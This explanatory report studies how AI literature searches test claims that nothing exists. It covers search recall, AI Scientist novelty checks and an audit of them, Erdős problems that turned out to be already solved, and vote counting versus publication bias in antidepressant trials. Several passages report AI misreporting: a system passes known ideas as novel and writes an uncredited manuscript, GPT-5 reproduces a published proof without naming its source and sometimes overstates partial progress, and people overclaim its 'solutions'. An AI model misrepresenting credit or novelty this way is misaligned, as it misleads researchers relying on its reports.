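|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 74% | 71% |
| 5 | 93% | 82% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 83% |

Because of the hidden papers, empty results can't multiply the odds by more than 1/0.2, or 5, however many times the assistant repeats the search. A user who treats 20 such runs as independent will be almost certain of a claim that has a one-in-six chance of being false.

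The five tools in the Spanish plume test missed many of the same articles. Together they found 57 of the 102, but they would have found about 78 if each had missed articles independently at its own rate. If there is an even chance that a single contrary paper exists, and all five tools fail to find one, the probability that there is none rises to 69%. It would have risen to 81% if their misses had been independent.

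Liu and colleagues found even more overlap. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each medical question four times as a patient, four times as a clinician and four times as a researcher. On average, a single response cited 39.2% of the studies in the Cochrane review. Together, the 36 responses to each question still missed 114 of the 442 studies. When ChatGPT answered the same prompt twice, an average of 80% of the included studies cited in either response appeared in both. ChatGPT's responses together cited 303 studies, and twice as many responses from Claude and Gemini added only 25.

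A second search helps most when it can reach papers that the first could not. In the music example, searching for "irrelevant sound" would probably add more than another combination of "music" and "reading". If the missing paper is behind a paywall, though, new wording won't help and the assistant needs a login. If only the full text mentions the result, the assistant needs a database that covers full texts.

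### Other AI tools and human searchers

AI search can achieve higher recall than 41%. The highest recent figure is a mean of 95.0%, reported by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, presented in November 2026. They tested Elicit, a research assistant that searches academic papers, against 888 Cochrane reviews. If a search had a 95% chance of finding a single contrary paper, an empty result would raise the probability that no such paper exists from 50% to about 95%.

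The test favoured the tool in some ways. The researchers, who all work for Pfizer or Elicit, used the titles of the finished reviews as queries, so each query used wording that experts had chosen after reading the literature. They counted only studies with a resolvable DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, which probably excludes some of the hardest papers to find. Their conference abstract also doesn't give the number of results per search, and a longer list can contain more of the relevant papers. In its own test on biomedical questions, Elicit reports an average recall of 60.3% within the first 50 results, against 47.4% for the next-best method.

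General research agents did much worse in *TaxoBench* (2026). The best agent in its main test retrieved 21% of the papers that experts had cited, and newer agents in a later test retrieved at most 25%.

An older comparison found far lower recall for Elicit. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, used Elicit to repeat four reviews and measured an average recall of 39.5%. That figure covers both searching and screening. Elicit missed 125 eligible studies, including 34 that its search found but its screening rejected. Most of the other 91 were already in the index that Elicit searches, so a larger index alone would not have recovered those.

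*Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method* shows how much a tool's search results can depend on the topic, even within one specialty. In a test using four reviews on glaucoma, an eye disease, Elicit found 15 of the 30 studies in one review but only 2 of the 32 in another.

Lau and Golder report a sensitivity of 94.5% for the original human searches, but this figure is partly circular. The list of eligible studies consisted of those the human reviewers had found plus 11 that only Elicit had found, so only those 11 could count as human misses. The Spanish plume test has the same limitation, because its 102 articles don't include any that Schultz's team missed.

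Studies of human searches find many mistakes. In *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019) checked the searches behind 137 reviews. They found that 78.1% contained an error that could reduce recall, and 54% left out synonyms. These figures don't measure how many studies the reviewers missed. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, describe an earlier study in which six of eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome had missed a total of 22 eligible trials.

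Experienced searchers can also get very different results on the same question. In *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies*, Dullea, Carrigan and colleagues (2026) had three librarians, each with over 20 years of experience, search the medical database MEDLINE for the same reviews. For one review, the librarian who used conventional methods found 58% of the included studies. The two who chose their terms with a word-frequency tool found 84% and 39%. This case was unusual, since the conventional search generally did better. A full review would also have searched other databases.

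An empty search therefore needs the same scrutiny whether a human or an AI ran it. Reviewers could estimate a search's recall by checking whether it finds papers they already know, but *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* reports that published reviews rarely include such a check.

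## Predicting that nobody has done it: novelty checks and the Erdős problems

Before running an experiment, some AI systems search for earlier work on each research idea they produce and decide whether it is new. Calling an idea new is an absence prediction, a prediction that nobody has done it before. Mathematicians make the same kind of prediction when they list a problem as unsolved, and AI searches have found published solutions to problems that one well-known list marked "open".

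### The first AI Scientist checks its own ideas

In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a program in which a language model proposes machine-learning ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, print the prompt for its novelty check, which works like this:

1. The model receives its idea and the instruction to be "a harsh critic for novelty".
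2. It writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and gets the top ten results with their abstracts.
3. It gives a verdict or writes another query. It has up to ten rounds but can stop after any of them.
4. It calls the idea "not novel" if it has found a paper that overlaps significantly. It calls the idea "novel" if it has found none after "sufficient searching".

Ideas that pass go on to the experiments, and the system discards the rest.

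In the last step, an empty search counts as confirmation. The prompt sets no standard for how much searching is sufficient, so the model could stop after one poor query. Harsh criticism doesn't help with a paper that never appears in the results. According to the prompt, queries work best when the model can recall a paper's exact title or authors. Such queries help it find papers it already knows, but the check matters most for unfamiliar ones.

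The model also judges its own ideas. The prompts for proposing and checking ideas both cast it as an ambitious PhD student who wants to publish. This could make its verdicts lenient, although the instruction to be harsh works against leniency.

### Twelve ideas, all passed as novel

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They supplied two starting ideas, and the system generated ten more and labelled all 12 as novel.

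At least four of the ideas were already known. One was micro-batching, which trains a model on very small groups of examples at a time. Another was e-fold cross-validation, which reduces the computation needed to test a model. Beel and colleagues had supplied this idea themselves, knowing that it had recently been published under the same name. The AI Scientist then wrote a manuscript about it that cited none of the existing papers, although Semantic Scholar listed them.

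Beel and colleagues blame the system's reliance on matching keywords. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*. Keyword matching doesn't explain the e-fold case very well, because a keyword search for the method's name should have found papers that use it. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the system never searched for the name, or retrieved the papers but didn't count them as overlapping.

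This was a small test on one topic, with a system and a model that are now old. The check had rejected some ideas in earlier trial runs, so it didn't always return "novel". Beel and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the 12 ideas may have been new to recommender systems, even if the techniques were familiar elsewhere.

Whether such an idea counts as new depends on the definition. When Shahid and colleagues had two experts sort 51 ideas by novelty, the experts agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers then adopted a lenient rule that counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation. An experiment on background music and reading could then be novel just because it tracked readers' eyes when earlier ones had used questionnaires. A prediction that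 nobody has done something becomes easier to confirm as it includes more detail.

### An audit with disguised papers

In October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues published a much larger test in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* They audited seven existing novelty checks and one of their own, ClaimNov, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in every check that needed a language model.

The researchers took 95 machine-learning papers that first appeared after March 2026, too late for Sonnet 4.6 to have seen them in training. They had the model rewrite each paper as a new proposal in four ways, producing 380 disguised copies, all of which a good novelty check should reject. The mildest version only changed "we did" to "we propose", while the strongest started from a different problem, renamed the method and removed specific numbers.

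Each check searched a pool that held the original paper and up to 19 similar, earlier ones. The researchers then removed the original and submitted the same proposal again. With no matching paper left in the pool, the check should have passed the proposal. Any rejection at this stage showed that the check could label a proposal "not novel" without finding the source.

Another test used 400 ideas that researchers later published in some form. Sonnet 4.6 generated 3,000 ideas from 30 papers, and Claude Opus 4.6 compared each idea's contributions with papers from before and after the March 2026 cut-off. The 400 came from ideas for which Opus found none of the contributions in the earlier papers it checked and at least one in the later papers. Rejecting any of the 400 counted as a false alarm.

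Four of the checks scored as follows. The filter in the second row comes from Chenglei Si and colleagues' study of AI-generated research ideas. CoI-Agent is a system that revises an idea after a rejection.

| Check | Copies rejected, original in pool | Same proposals rejected, original removed | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (first version) | 380 (100%) | 91 (24%) | 52% |
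| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 (100%) | 359 (94%) | 96% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 (97%) | 31 (8%) | 4% |
| ClaimNov | 367 (97%) | 18 (5%) | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' filter caught every copy but rejected nearly everything else. It was only 1.06 times as likely to reject a proposal when the original was in the pool as when it wasn't, so a rejection was almost no evidence of earlier work. This ratio was about 4 for the AI Scientist, 12 for CoI-Agent and 20 for ClaimNov.

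Part of the explanation is that the filter compares an idea with up to five papers, one at a time, and rejects it if any of them seems to match. If each comparison had an independent 44% chance of a false match, the filter would reject a new idea 94% of the time after five comparisons. The prediction that somebody has already done something can therefore be as hard to refute as the prediction that nobody has.

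At the other extreme, a check called ARC compares keywords without using a language model. In a slightly larger set of 400 copies, it caught 90 of the 100 that changed only the voice and none of the 300 with stronger disguises. It raised no false alarms, so it would look like the best check in the audit if judged on that figure alone.

CoI-Agent did well, but it passes an idea as novel if its search returns nothing, which is the same error as in a careless literature sweep. The audit always gave the search some papers to return, so it couldn't show how often this rule causes mistakes.

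### Comparing claims one at a time

Most proposals combine old and new parts, which makes a single verdict on the whole proposal difficult. ClaimNov separates the parts before judging them:

1. **Extract claims.** A small language model lists one to four contributions and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result.
2. **Find earlier claims.** For each contribution, an embedding search retrieves the most similar claims of the same type from the earlier papers.
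3. **Rate the overlap.** The small model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered).
4. **Judge the proposal.** Sonnet 4.6 reads the claims, their closest matches, the ratings and the abstracts. It rejects the proposal only if one paper already addresses the same core problem with the same core approach, and it names that paper.

ClaimNov also calculates a coverage score for each claim. It converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, puts them in descending order as *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ and so on, and gives each one half the weight of the one before:

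coverage = (*e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

Suppose one earlier claim fully covers the new one and nine others are unrelated. The coverage is then 1/1.998, or about 0.5, so the claim looks half new although someone has already made it. An average like this is suited to measuring how crowded a topic is, but a single paper can refute a prediction that nobody has made the claim. Liu and colleagues found no good cut-off for turning the scores into verdicts, so the final judge sees the separate ratings.

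When the same judge read only the eight most similar abstracts, without the list of claims, its false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. Rejecting a proposal whenever an earlier paper covered any central claim raised the rate to 56.8%. The researchers also inserted one published contribution into each of 100 ideas that were later realised. ClaimNov kept 91 of these mixed proposals and CoI-Agent kept 76.

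A human check of the labels makes the false-alarm rates harder to interpret. Annotators compared 45 of the later-realised ideas with the 20 most similar earlier papers for each. They confirmed 28 as novel and judged that the other 17 had appeared in earlier papers. After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the 400 ideas were novel. Some of the AI Scientist's "false alarms" were therefore probably correct, since it rejected 11 of the 17 repeats as well as 11 of the 28 novel ideas.

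ClaimNov rejected two of the 28 novel ideas and none of the 17 repeats. The sample is small, only one person judged each idea, and experts often disagree about novelty. Still, ClaimNov's 97% catch rate applies to copies that restate a whole paper. The rate may be much lower for ideas that repeat earlier work by coincidence, which are the repeats that matter when a system checks its own ideas.

### Was search the weak link?

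The AI Scientist passed all 12 ideas as novel in Beel and colleagues' test and caught all 380 copies in the audit. The most obvious difference between the tests is how hard the earlier paper was to find. In Beel and colleagues' test, the system had to find it among the millions of papers on Semantic Scholar, while the audit's pool held at most 20 papers. Each query in the audit returned ten, so two or three different queries could show the model nearly all of them. This suggests that the early system failed mainly because it didn't find the right papers.

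The audit also replaced GPT-4o with a much newer judge, and keyword search with embeddings. The copies matched their sources more closely than a general idea about micro-batching matches any one paper. The new judge may also have been more willing to reject proposals, since it turned down 24% of them even after the original paper was gone. Researchers could separate these causes by running the old judge on the small pools and the new judge on Semantic Scholar.

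The audit did not test open search. When the researchers enlarged the pools from 20 to about 200 papers, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 most heavily disguised copies, down from 35, and a real literature is many thousands of times larger than those pools.

A smaller disagreement is over what the AI Scientist does when ten rounds pass without a verdict. Shahid and colleagues write that it treats the idea as novel, but Liu and colleagues, who adapted the released check for their audit, report that it treats the idea as not novel. Users need to know which default a system has, because it can decide an absence prediction without any evidence.

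### What "open" meant on the list of Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, scattered across papers, books and talks. In early 2024, Thomas Bloom started a website that collects them and marks each one "open" or "solved". By the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open.

The site labelled a problem "open" when a search had found no solution, whether or not one existed. In Bloom's words, the label meant "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, similarly say it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician had looked for a published solution and failed to find one. Each label was therefore a prediction that no solution had been published, backed by a search of unknown quality.

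Wrongly predicting that nobody has solved a problem can waste researchers' time. Mehtaab Sawhney, one of the paper's authors, had worked on problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to others before he found that a 1976 paper, unhelpfully titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", had solved it.

In October 2025, Sawhney gave GPT-5 a screenshot of problem 339. The problem came from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, too many to check quickly by hand, but the model found a published solution on the first query. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then ran a similar search for every problem marked open. Their prompt included the problem and told GPT-5 to look for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label.

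The searches found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten more. Several examples show why people had missed them:

- **Different vocabulary.** Problem 515 asks about a path along which certain integrals stay finite. A 1984 paper proved a more general result about subharmonic functions, without mentioning Erdős or the problem.
- **A passing remark.** Problem 1043 asks whether a region defined by a polynomial always has a shadow of length 2 or less in some direction. A 1961 paper answered no, with an example whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction. The answer was a brief comment between two theorems, most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, and even a review of the 1961 paper had overlooked it.
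- **A missing step.** For problem 750, which asks about large sets of unconnected points in a network, GPT-5 found a partial result stated in another form. An earlier paper had shown that, among any *m* points, one can choose (1 − ε)*m* that split into two groups with no connections inside either group. The larger group has at least half of the chosen points, which gives the unconnected set the problem asks for.

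A keyword search would probably have missed the first and third results, and someone who read only the abstracts would have missed the second. GPT-5 had to recognise that a theorem answered a question its authors had not asked.

### How a search result became a claim of new proofs

The first public account was accurate. It credited GPT-5 with "realizing" that problem 339 "had been solved 20 years ago", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Sellke then wrote that the model had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, relayed this in a post saying that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

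Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised. The Decoder notes that "found solutions" can mean either looking up a proof or inventing one.

The larger mistake was to replace "listed as open" with "previously unsolved". A problem could be listed as open simply because the site's maintainer didn't know of a solution. GPT-5's searches had just found existing solutions to ten such problems, so the post relied on ten predictions that its own evidence had refuted.

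AI did contribute new mathematics in the same project. Sawhney and Sellke settled problem 848 using an idea from GPT-5 together with suggestions from people on the website.

### What later tallies show

Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" since October, mostly through improved literature searches. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a review of AI in mathematics, summarises a public record of this work, which listed AI literature searches for 77 problems as of July 2026. Some of the 77 may not have had a published solution, because the category also includes searches that found related work.

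The same record lists 24 problems for which AI produced a result without significant human help and someone found comparable literature afterwards. A correct new proof doesn't show that nobody had proved the result before. When AI solved problem 728 more or less on its own in January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao called it a milestone partly because nobody had found the result in the existing literature. Tao wrote that in most previous cases, people had later found an earlier solution.

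Another project used AI to screen 700 problems marked open, with human experts evaluating the results. It addressed 13 of them, five with apparently new solutions and eight by finding solutions already in print. *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, since most of the 13 were solved by finding existing solutions. The eight also don't give a reliable estimate of how many problems were wrongly marked open, because the screening could have missed other published solutions.

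Researchers still make this mistake with carefully chosen problems. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI, dropped a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list in group theory, because the answer was already in the literature.

### Why these searches overturned the prediction

Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 precisely stated problems to search for. An Erdős problem is usually a short mathematical statement, and a paper proves it, disproves it or does neither. The AI Scientist had to find a paper that "significantly overlaps" with a loosely described experiment, which makes a match much easier to dismiss. The precise statements also allowed GPT-5 to search by mathematical content when a paper worded the problem differently.

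The two tasks rewarded different outcomes as well. For Sawhney and Sellke, success meant finding a paper that contradicted the label, and a search that found nothing left the website unchanged. For the AI Scientist, finding nothing let its idea go ahead. The prompt for GPT-5 also mentioned the prediction but told the model to search anyway, much like the "seek-disconfirming" instruction that helped most of Xiao and Yu's agents.

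A mathematician could then check the answer by reading the proof. Bubeck and colleagues report that GPT-5's references were generally accurate and that they never saw it falsely claim to have found a correct one, although it sometimes overstated partial progress. This made the searches useful even if many failed. Ten solutions among roughly 700 open problems is a success rate of about 1.5%, but each solution refuted the prediction that nobody had solved that problem, regardless of the other searches.

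These differences can't explain the whole contrast. GPT-5 was a newer model than the one Beel and colleagues used, and it could search the web and read full papers, while the AI Scientist saw only abstracts. The Erdős problems were also a promising target, because they included many old questions whose solutions had appeared in obscure places.

Another example in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the task. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many checks a certain kind of error-detecting code needs for a network of *n* points. After several faulty arguments, the model proved that the code needs at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down. The researchers found a construction that used exactly this many checks and believed they had answered a question they had been curious about for years.

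The researchers then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier, with a proof identical to GPT-5's. The model had probably reproduced the proof from its training data without giving the source. When the researchers asked a fresh session of GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the question, it gave the answer and named Alon's paper. This was one trial, and the researchers already knew what to look for, but it suggests that a model asked to solve a problem can leave out a precedent that it would report if asked for one.

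An empty search is still not conclusive. After October 2025, Bloom, Tao and others began posting reports of AI searches that had found no solution to particular Erdős problems. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that a published solution is unlikely to exist. Its value depends on the search's recall, as the calculations for the Spanish plume test showed. Recall can't be estimated from the successful searches alone, because they leave out every solution that GPT-5 missed.

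## Counting studies for and against: the antidepressant trials

A single paper can show that someone has already solved a problem, but it can rarely settle whether music affects reading or a drug relieves depression. To test a prediction that something has no effect, an assistant has to combine the results of many studies. The simplest method is vote counting, in which the assistant accepts the result that most of the studies found.

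Vote counting tends to miss a real effect when studies are small, and tends to show an effect whether or not there is one when journals publish mostly successful studies. The second problem is unusually well documented for antidepressants, because the US drug regulator held the results of trials that never appeared in journals.

### Twenty small studies of a real effect

Suppose background music lowers reading comprehension by 0.3 standard deviations, or 3 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Twenty research teams each compare 25 people who read with music to 25 who read in silence.

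Each team divides the difference it measures by its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The result is a z-score. With *n* people per group and a true effect of *d* standard deviations, the average z-score is:

*d* × √(*n*/2) = 0.3 × √12.5 = 1.06

A team calls its result significant if the z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Because the average z-score is only 1.06, about 18% of teams will get a significant result. This percentage is the study's statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

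About four of the 20 studies will therefore be significant. An assistant that labels every non-significant study "no effect" will count 16 votes for the prediction and four against, and report that music doesn't affect comprehension.

Meta-analysis averages the measured effects instead, giving more weight to more precise studies. These 20 studies are equally precise, so a plain average will do. Averaging them divides the standard error by √20, which raises the expected z-score from 1.06 to 1.06 × √20, or 4.7. If music had no effect, a score that far from zero would turn up about twice in a million attempts. The 20 studies together are therefore strong evidence against the prediction, even though the vote count favored it 16 to four.

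The vote count goes wrong because it ignores the size of each effect. A team that measured a loss of 0.5 standard deviations would have a z-score of about 1.8, and its study would count as "no effect", the same as a study that measured no loss. *Why vote-counting is bad*, part of an online teaching text, gives an example of three studies with similar estimates. Only the largest study's result is significant, although one of the smaller studies measured a bigger effect. A vote counter would conclude that the evidence is inconsistent and that most of the studies found no effect.

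### Why more studies make the count worse

In *Vote counting methods in research synthesis* (1980), the statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed that when studies have low power, adding more of them makes the count more certain to miss a real effect.

The reason is the same as for a biased coin. The share of significant studies settles towards their power as the number of studies grows. If the power is 18%, the share settles near 18%, and a majority becomes less and less likely. This table continues the music example:

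| Number of studies | Chance that most are significant | Chance that the pooled result is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 92% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 99.7% |
| 50 | less than one in ten million | over 99.99% |

Counting studies becomes reliable only when their power is above the share of votes needed to win. For an effect of 0.3 and a simple majority, that takes about 86 people per group. With 100 per group, power would be about 56%, and adding studies would make the correct verdict more likely.

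Some vote counters sort studies into three categories and take the largest as the result: significant in one direction, significant in the other, and not significant. Viechtbauer (2016), in lecture slides on meta-analysis, notes that this version has the same flaw when power is low. A smaller share of significant studies is enough to find an effect, but 18% is still far too few.

Low power is common. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, cite evidence that most statistical tests in political science are severely underpowered. An assistant that counted all the tests in such a field, including unpublished ones, would find most of them non-significant even if many of the effects were real.

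Reading more papers may therefore make a false prediction of no effect look better supported. By contrast, when a paper could refute a prediction that something is absent, reading more can only improve the chance of finding that paper.

### The counts that Cochrane allows

In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting by statistical significance "unacceptable". They prefer meta-analysis, which needs an effect size and a measure of precision from each study. When papers don't report both, McKenzie and Brennan accept three weaker methods, each of which answers a narrower question.

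If the studies report effects but not their precision, reviewers can give the median and range of the effects. These describe how large the observed effects were, but don't account for differences in study size.

Reviewers can use Fisher's method to combine results when studies report little more than a p-value and a direction. They convert each result to a one-sided p-value for the same direction and calculate −2 times the sum of the p-values' natural logarithms. They then compare the total with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per study. Two studies with one-sided p-values of 0.08 give a total of 10.1 and a combined p-value of 0.039, though neither would have counted as a vote for an effect on its own. But the method tests only whether there is an effect in at least one study, and does not estimate the effect's size.

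Reviewers can count how many studies found a result in each direction, whether or not it was statistically significant. If there is no effect, about half should fall in each direction, and a sign test shows whether the split is too uneven to be plausibly due to chance.

In the music example, about 86% of the studies, or roughly 17 of the 20, should find lower comprehension with music. If there were no effect, a split at least as uneven as 17 to three would occur only 0.3% of the time. A sign test on 20 such studies has about a 94% chance of detecting the effect, which is close to the 99.7% for pooling and far better than counting significant results. Most of the 16 studies that had counted as votes for "no effect" lean towards harm, and the sign test uses the direction of their results.

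The direction count still ignores the size of each study and the size of its effect. McKenzie and Brennan advise reviewers to report it alongside any effect sizes they have. An even split doesn't confirm a prediction of no effect, because a sign test on a few studies itself has low power. Showing that an effect is negligible takes a test designed for that purpose.

### When journals leave out the failures

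So far, the assistant has had access to all 20 music studies. Suppose instead that journals publish every significant result but only one in five non-significant results. The assistant would then find about four studies that report an effect and three that don't, so selective publication alone would have turned a majority against an effect into a majority for one.

This time the verdict is right, but only by accident. If *P* is the share of studies that are significant and journals are *r* times as likely to publish those, significant studies form the published majority whenever:

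*r* > (1 − *P*)/*P*

Suppose significant results are *r* times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones. If the effect is real and studies have 18% power, most published studies report a significant effect once *r* exceeds 4.6. If there is no effect, 5% of studies are still significant by chance, and most published studies report a significant effect once *r* exceeds 19. These false positives should split evenly between benefit and harm, but researchers who expect one direction may leave results in the other unpublished.

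Briggs and colleagues estimate that real values of *r* can be this high. They used language models, checked against expert coding, to classify 101,475 articles from 156 political science journals. Among articles that used statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in their abstracts, while over 90% highlighted at least one significant result. They compared these shares with those expected at plausible levels of statistical power and concluded that significant results were 10 to 100 times as likely as null results to enter the published record.

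A simplified calculation shows where such numbers come from. If half of all studies gave null results but only 2% of published studies did, a significant result would have to be 49 times as likely to be published as a null one. This estimate depends on the assumed share of null results among all studies, which nobody can observe directly. It also combines several causes, including researchers who abandon null results, authors who leave them out of abstracts and editors who reject them.

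Some of the evidence that Briggs and colleagues review suggests that selection happens before a paper reaches a journal. In one programme of survey experiments, researchers were less likely to write up and submit their null results. An analysis of confidential journal submissions found that manuscripts already showed signs of selection for statistical significance when they were submitted, and that peer review changed this pattern little.

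Journals seem to publish more null results when they commit to a paper before the results are known. Briggs and colleagues cite a comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary articles reported significant results, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals assess before the researchers collect their data. The registered reports may have tested riskier hypotheses, so the format may not account for the whole difference. In political science, preregistered studies were only slightly more likely to report null or mixed findings.

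Selective publication inflates the average effect as well as the vote count. With 25 people per group, a study of music must measure an effect of at least 0.55 standard deviations to be significant, almost twice the true effect of 0.3. The significant studies average about 0.7 and the others about 0.2, so pooling the four significant and three non-significant published studies would give an effect of nearly 0.5. Meta-analysis corrects the error caused by counting studies, but it still leaves out the unpublished ones.

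Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found a similar inflation when a reviewer selected the results. The review they criticised was about whether people with better "situation awareness", roughly knowing what is going on around them, perform tasks better. It averaged only significant and nearly significant results. Bakdash and colleagues collected all 241 correlations from 38 of the reviewed papers and estimated an average of 0.29. The filtered average was 0.46, higher than 92% of the individual correlations.

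The same review gave a paper its top score if at least one result was significant. The typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation were 0.29, a single test would be significant about 41% of the time, and at least one of three independent tests would be significant about 80% of the time. If there were no correlation, a paper with ten independent tests would still have a 40% chance of getting the top score. An assistant follows much the same rule if it labels a whole paper "effect found" because of one significant result in the abstract.

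### What happened to the antidepressant trials

Researchers usually can't count unpublished studies. Antidepressants are an exception because companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must submit their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA receives each trial's plan as well as its results, so its reviewers can judge success on the main outcome the company chose in advance.

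Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's records with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive and the other 36 negative or questionable:

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
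| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Suppose an assistant had tested the prediction that antidepressants work no better than a placebo. It would have counted 38 FDA judgments against the prediction and 36 for it, but 48 journal articles against it and 3 for it.

Neither count describes the drugs well. Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data and found an average benefit of 0.31 standard deviations, and each of the 12 drugs did better than a placebo. The prediction of no effect was therefore false, and the near-tie in the FDA's records partly reflects trials too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. The published results correctly showed a benefit but exaggerated it. Pooling them gave an average of 0.41, about a third more than the FDA's data.

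This matters when the prediction is about the size of the effect. A doctor who considered any benefit below 0.35 too small to justify the side effects would favor prescribing the drugs based on the journals, but not based on the FDA's data.

de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, extended the comparison to 105 trials, including the original 74. They counted questionable trials as negative and followed what happened to the results at each stage:

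| Stage | Appear positive | Appear negative | Share that appear negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's records | 53 | 52 | 50% |
| Published in a journal | 52 | 25 | 32% |
| After authors switched or omitted outcomes | 62 | 15 | 19% |
| After abstracts claimed success despite the results | 67 | 10 | 13% |

The first step is publication bias, since almost all the positive trials appeared in journals but fewer than half of the negative ones did. Ten negative trials were then reported as positive because the authors left out an unfavourable outcome or promoted a better one in its place. A reader of the article couldn't detect this without the trial's original plan.

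The last step in the table is spin, wording that makes a result sound better than it was. Five articles reported a non-significant main outcome but concluded in the abstract that the drug worked. Of the ten trials that still appeared negative, five had milder spin, such as a remark that the drug was numerically better than the placebo. A sixth had no abstract, and its discussion mentioned a trend towards efficacy. Articles on only four of the 77 published trials stated clearly that the drug had not worked better than the placebo.

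A careful assistant could catch spin by reading the results in the full text, and a switched outcome by comparing the article with the registered plan. Neither check would find the 27 negative trials missing from the journals. An assistant could find those only in the FDA's records or another source outside the literature.

The positive trials were also cited more often, averaging 92 citations each, compared with 32 for the published negative trials. A search engine that ranks papers partly by citations would therefore tend to show the positive trials first, and an assistant that reads only the top results may miss the negative ones.

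Language models may add to this bias when they suggest papers from memory. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the references from passages of machine-learning papers and asked models to suggest replacements. The models favoured highly cited work even more than the human authors had. The experiment didn't concern positive and negative results, but in a field like antidepressants, favouring highly cited papers would also mean favouring positive trials.

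The most extreme figures come from older drugs. In a 2022 update, Turner and colleagues found that journals had transparently reported nearly half of the unsuccessful trials of four newer antidepressants, up from about one in ten for the older drugs. An assistant that searches the literature will still find the older articles, and few of them give any sign of what is missing.

### Which null predictions gain and which lose

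When the prediction is that there is no effect, low power and selective publication bias the count of studies in opposite directions, so they can partly cancel out. A user can't rely on this, because the balance depends on the size of the studies and the number of unpublished results, which is usually unknown.

The distortion's effect on an absence prediction depends on what is predicted to be missing from the literature. The table compares a no-effect prediction with two absence predictions about an imaginary drug. "Helps" means the distortion makes the assistant more likely to confirm the prediction, whether or not the prediction is true.

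| Distortion | "The drug has no effect" | "No published trial reports that the drug worked" | "No published trial reports that the drug failed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting significant results from small trials | helps | helps, if there are few trials | hurts |
| Leaving failed trials unpublished | hurts | hurts, because successes are easier to find among fewer papers | helps |
| Switching outcomes or adding spin | hurts | hurts | helps |
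| Citing positive trials more often | hurts | hurts | helps |

If companies never publish their failed trials, the prediction that no published trial reports a failure may be true. But it covers only published trials, and the user wants to know how the drug did in all of them. An assistant could search the literature perfectly, confirm the prediction, and still leave the user with the false impression that the drug has never failed.

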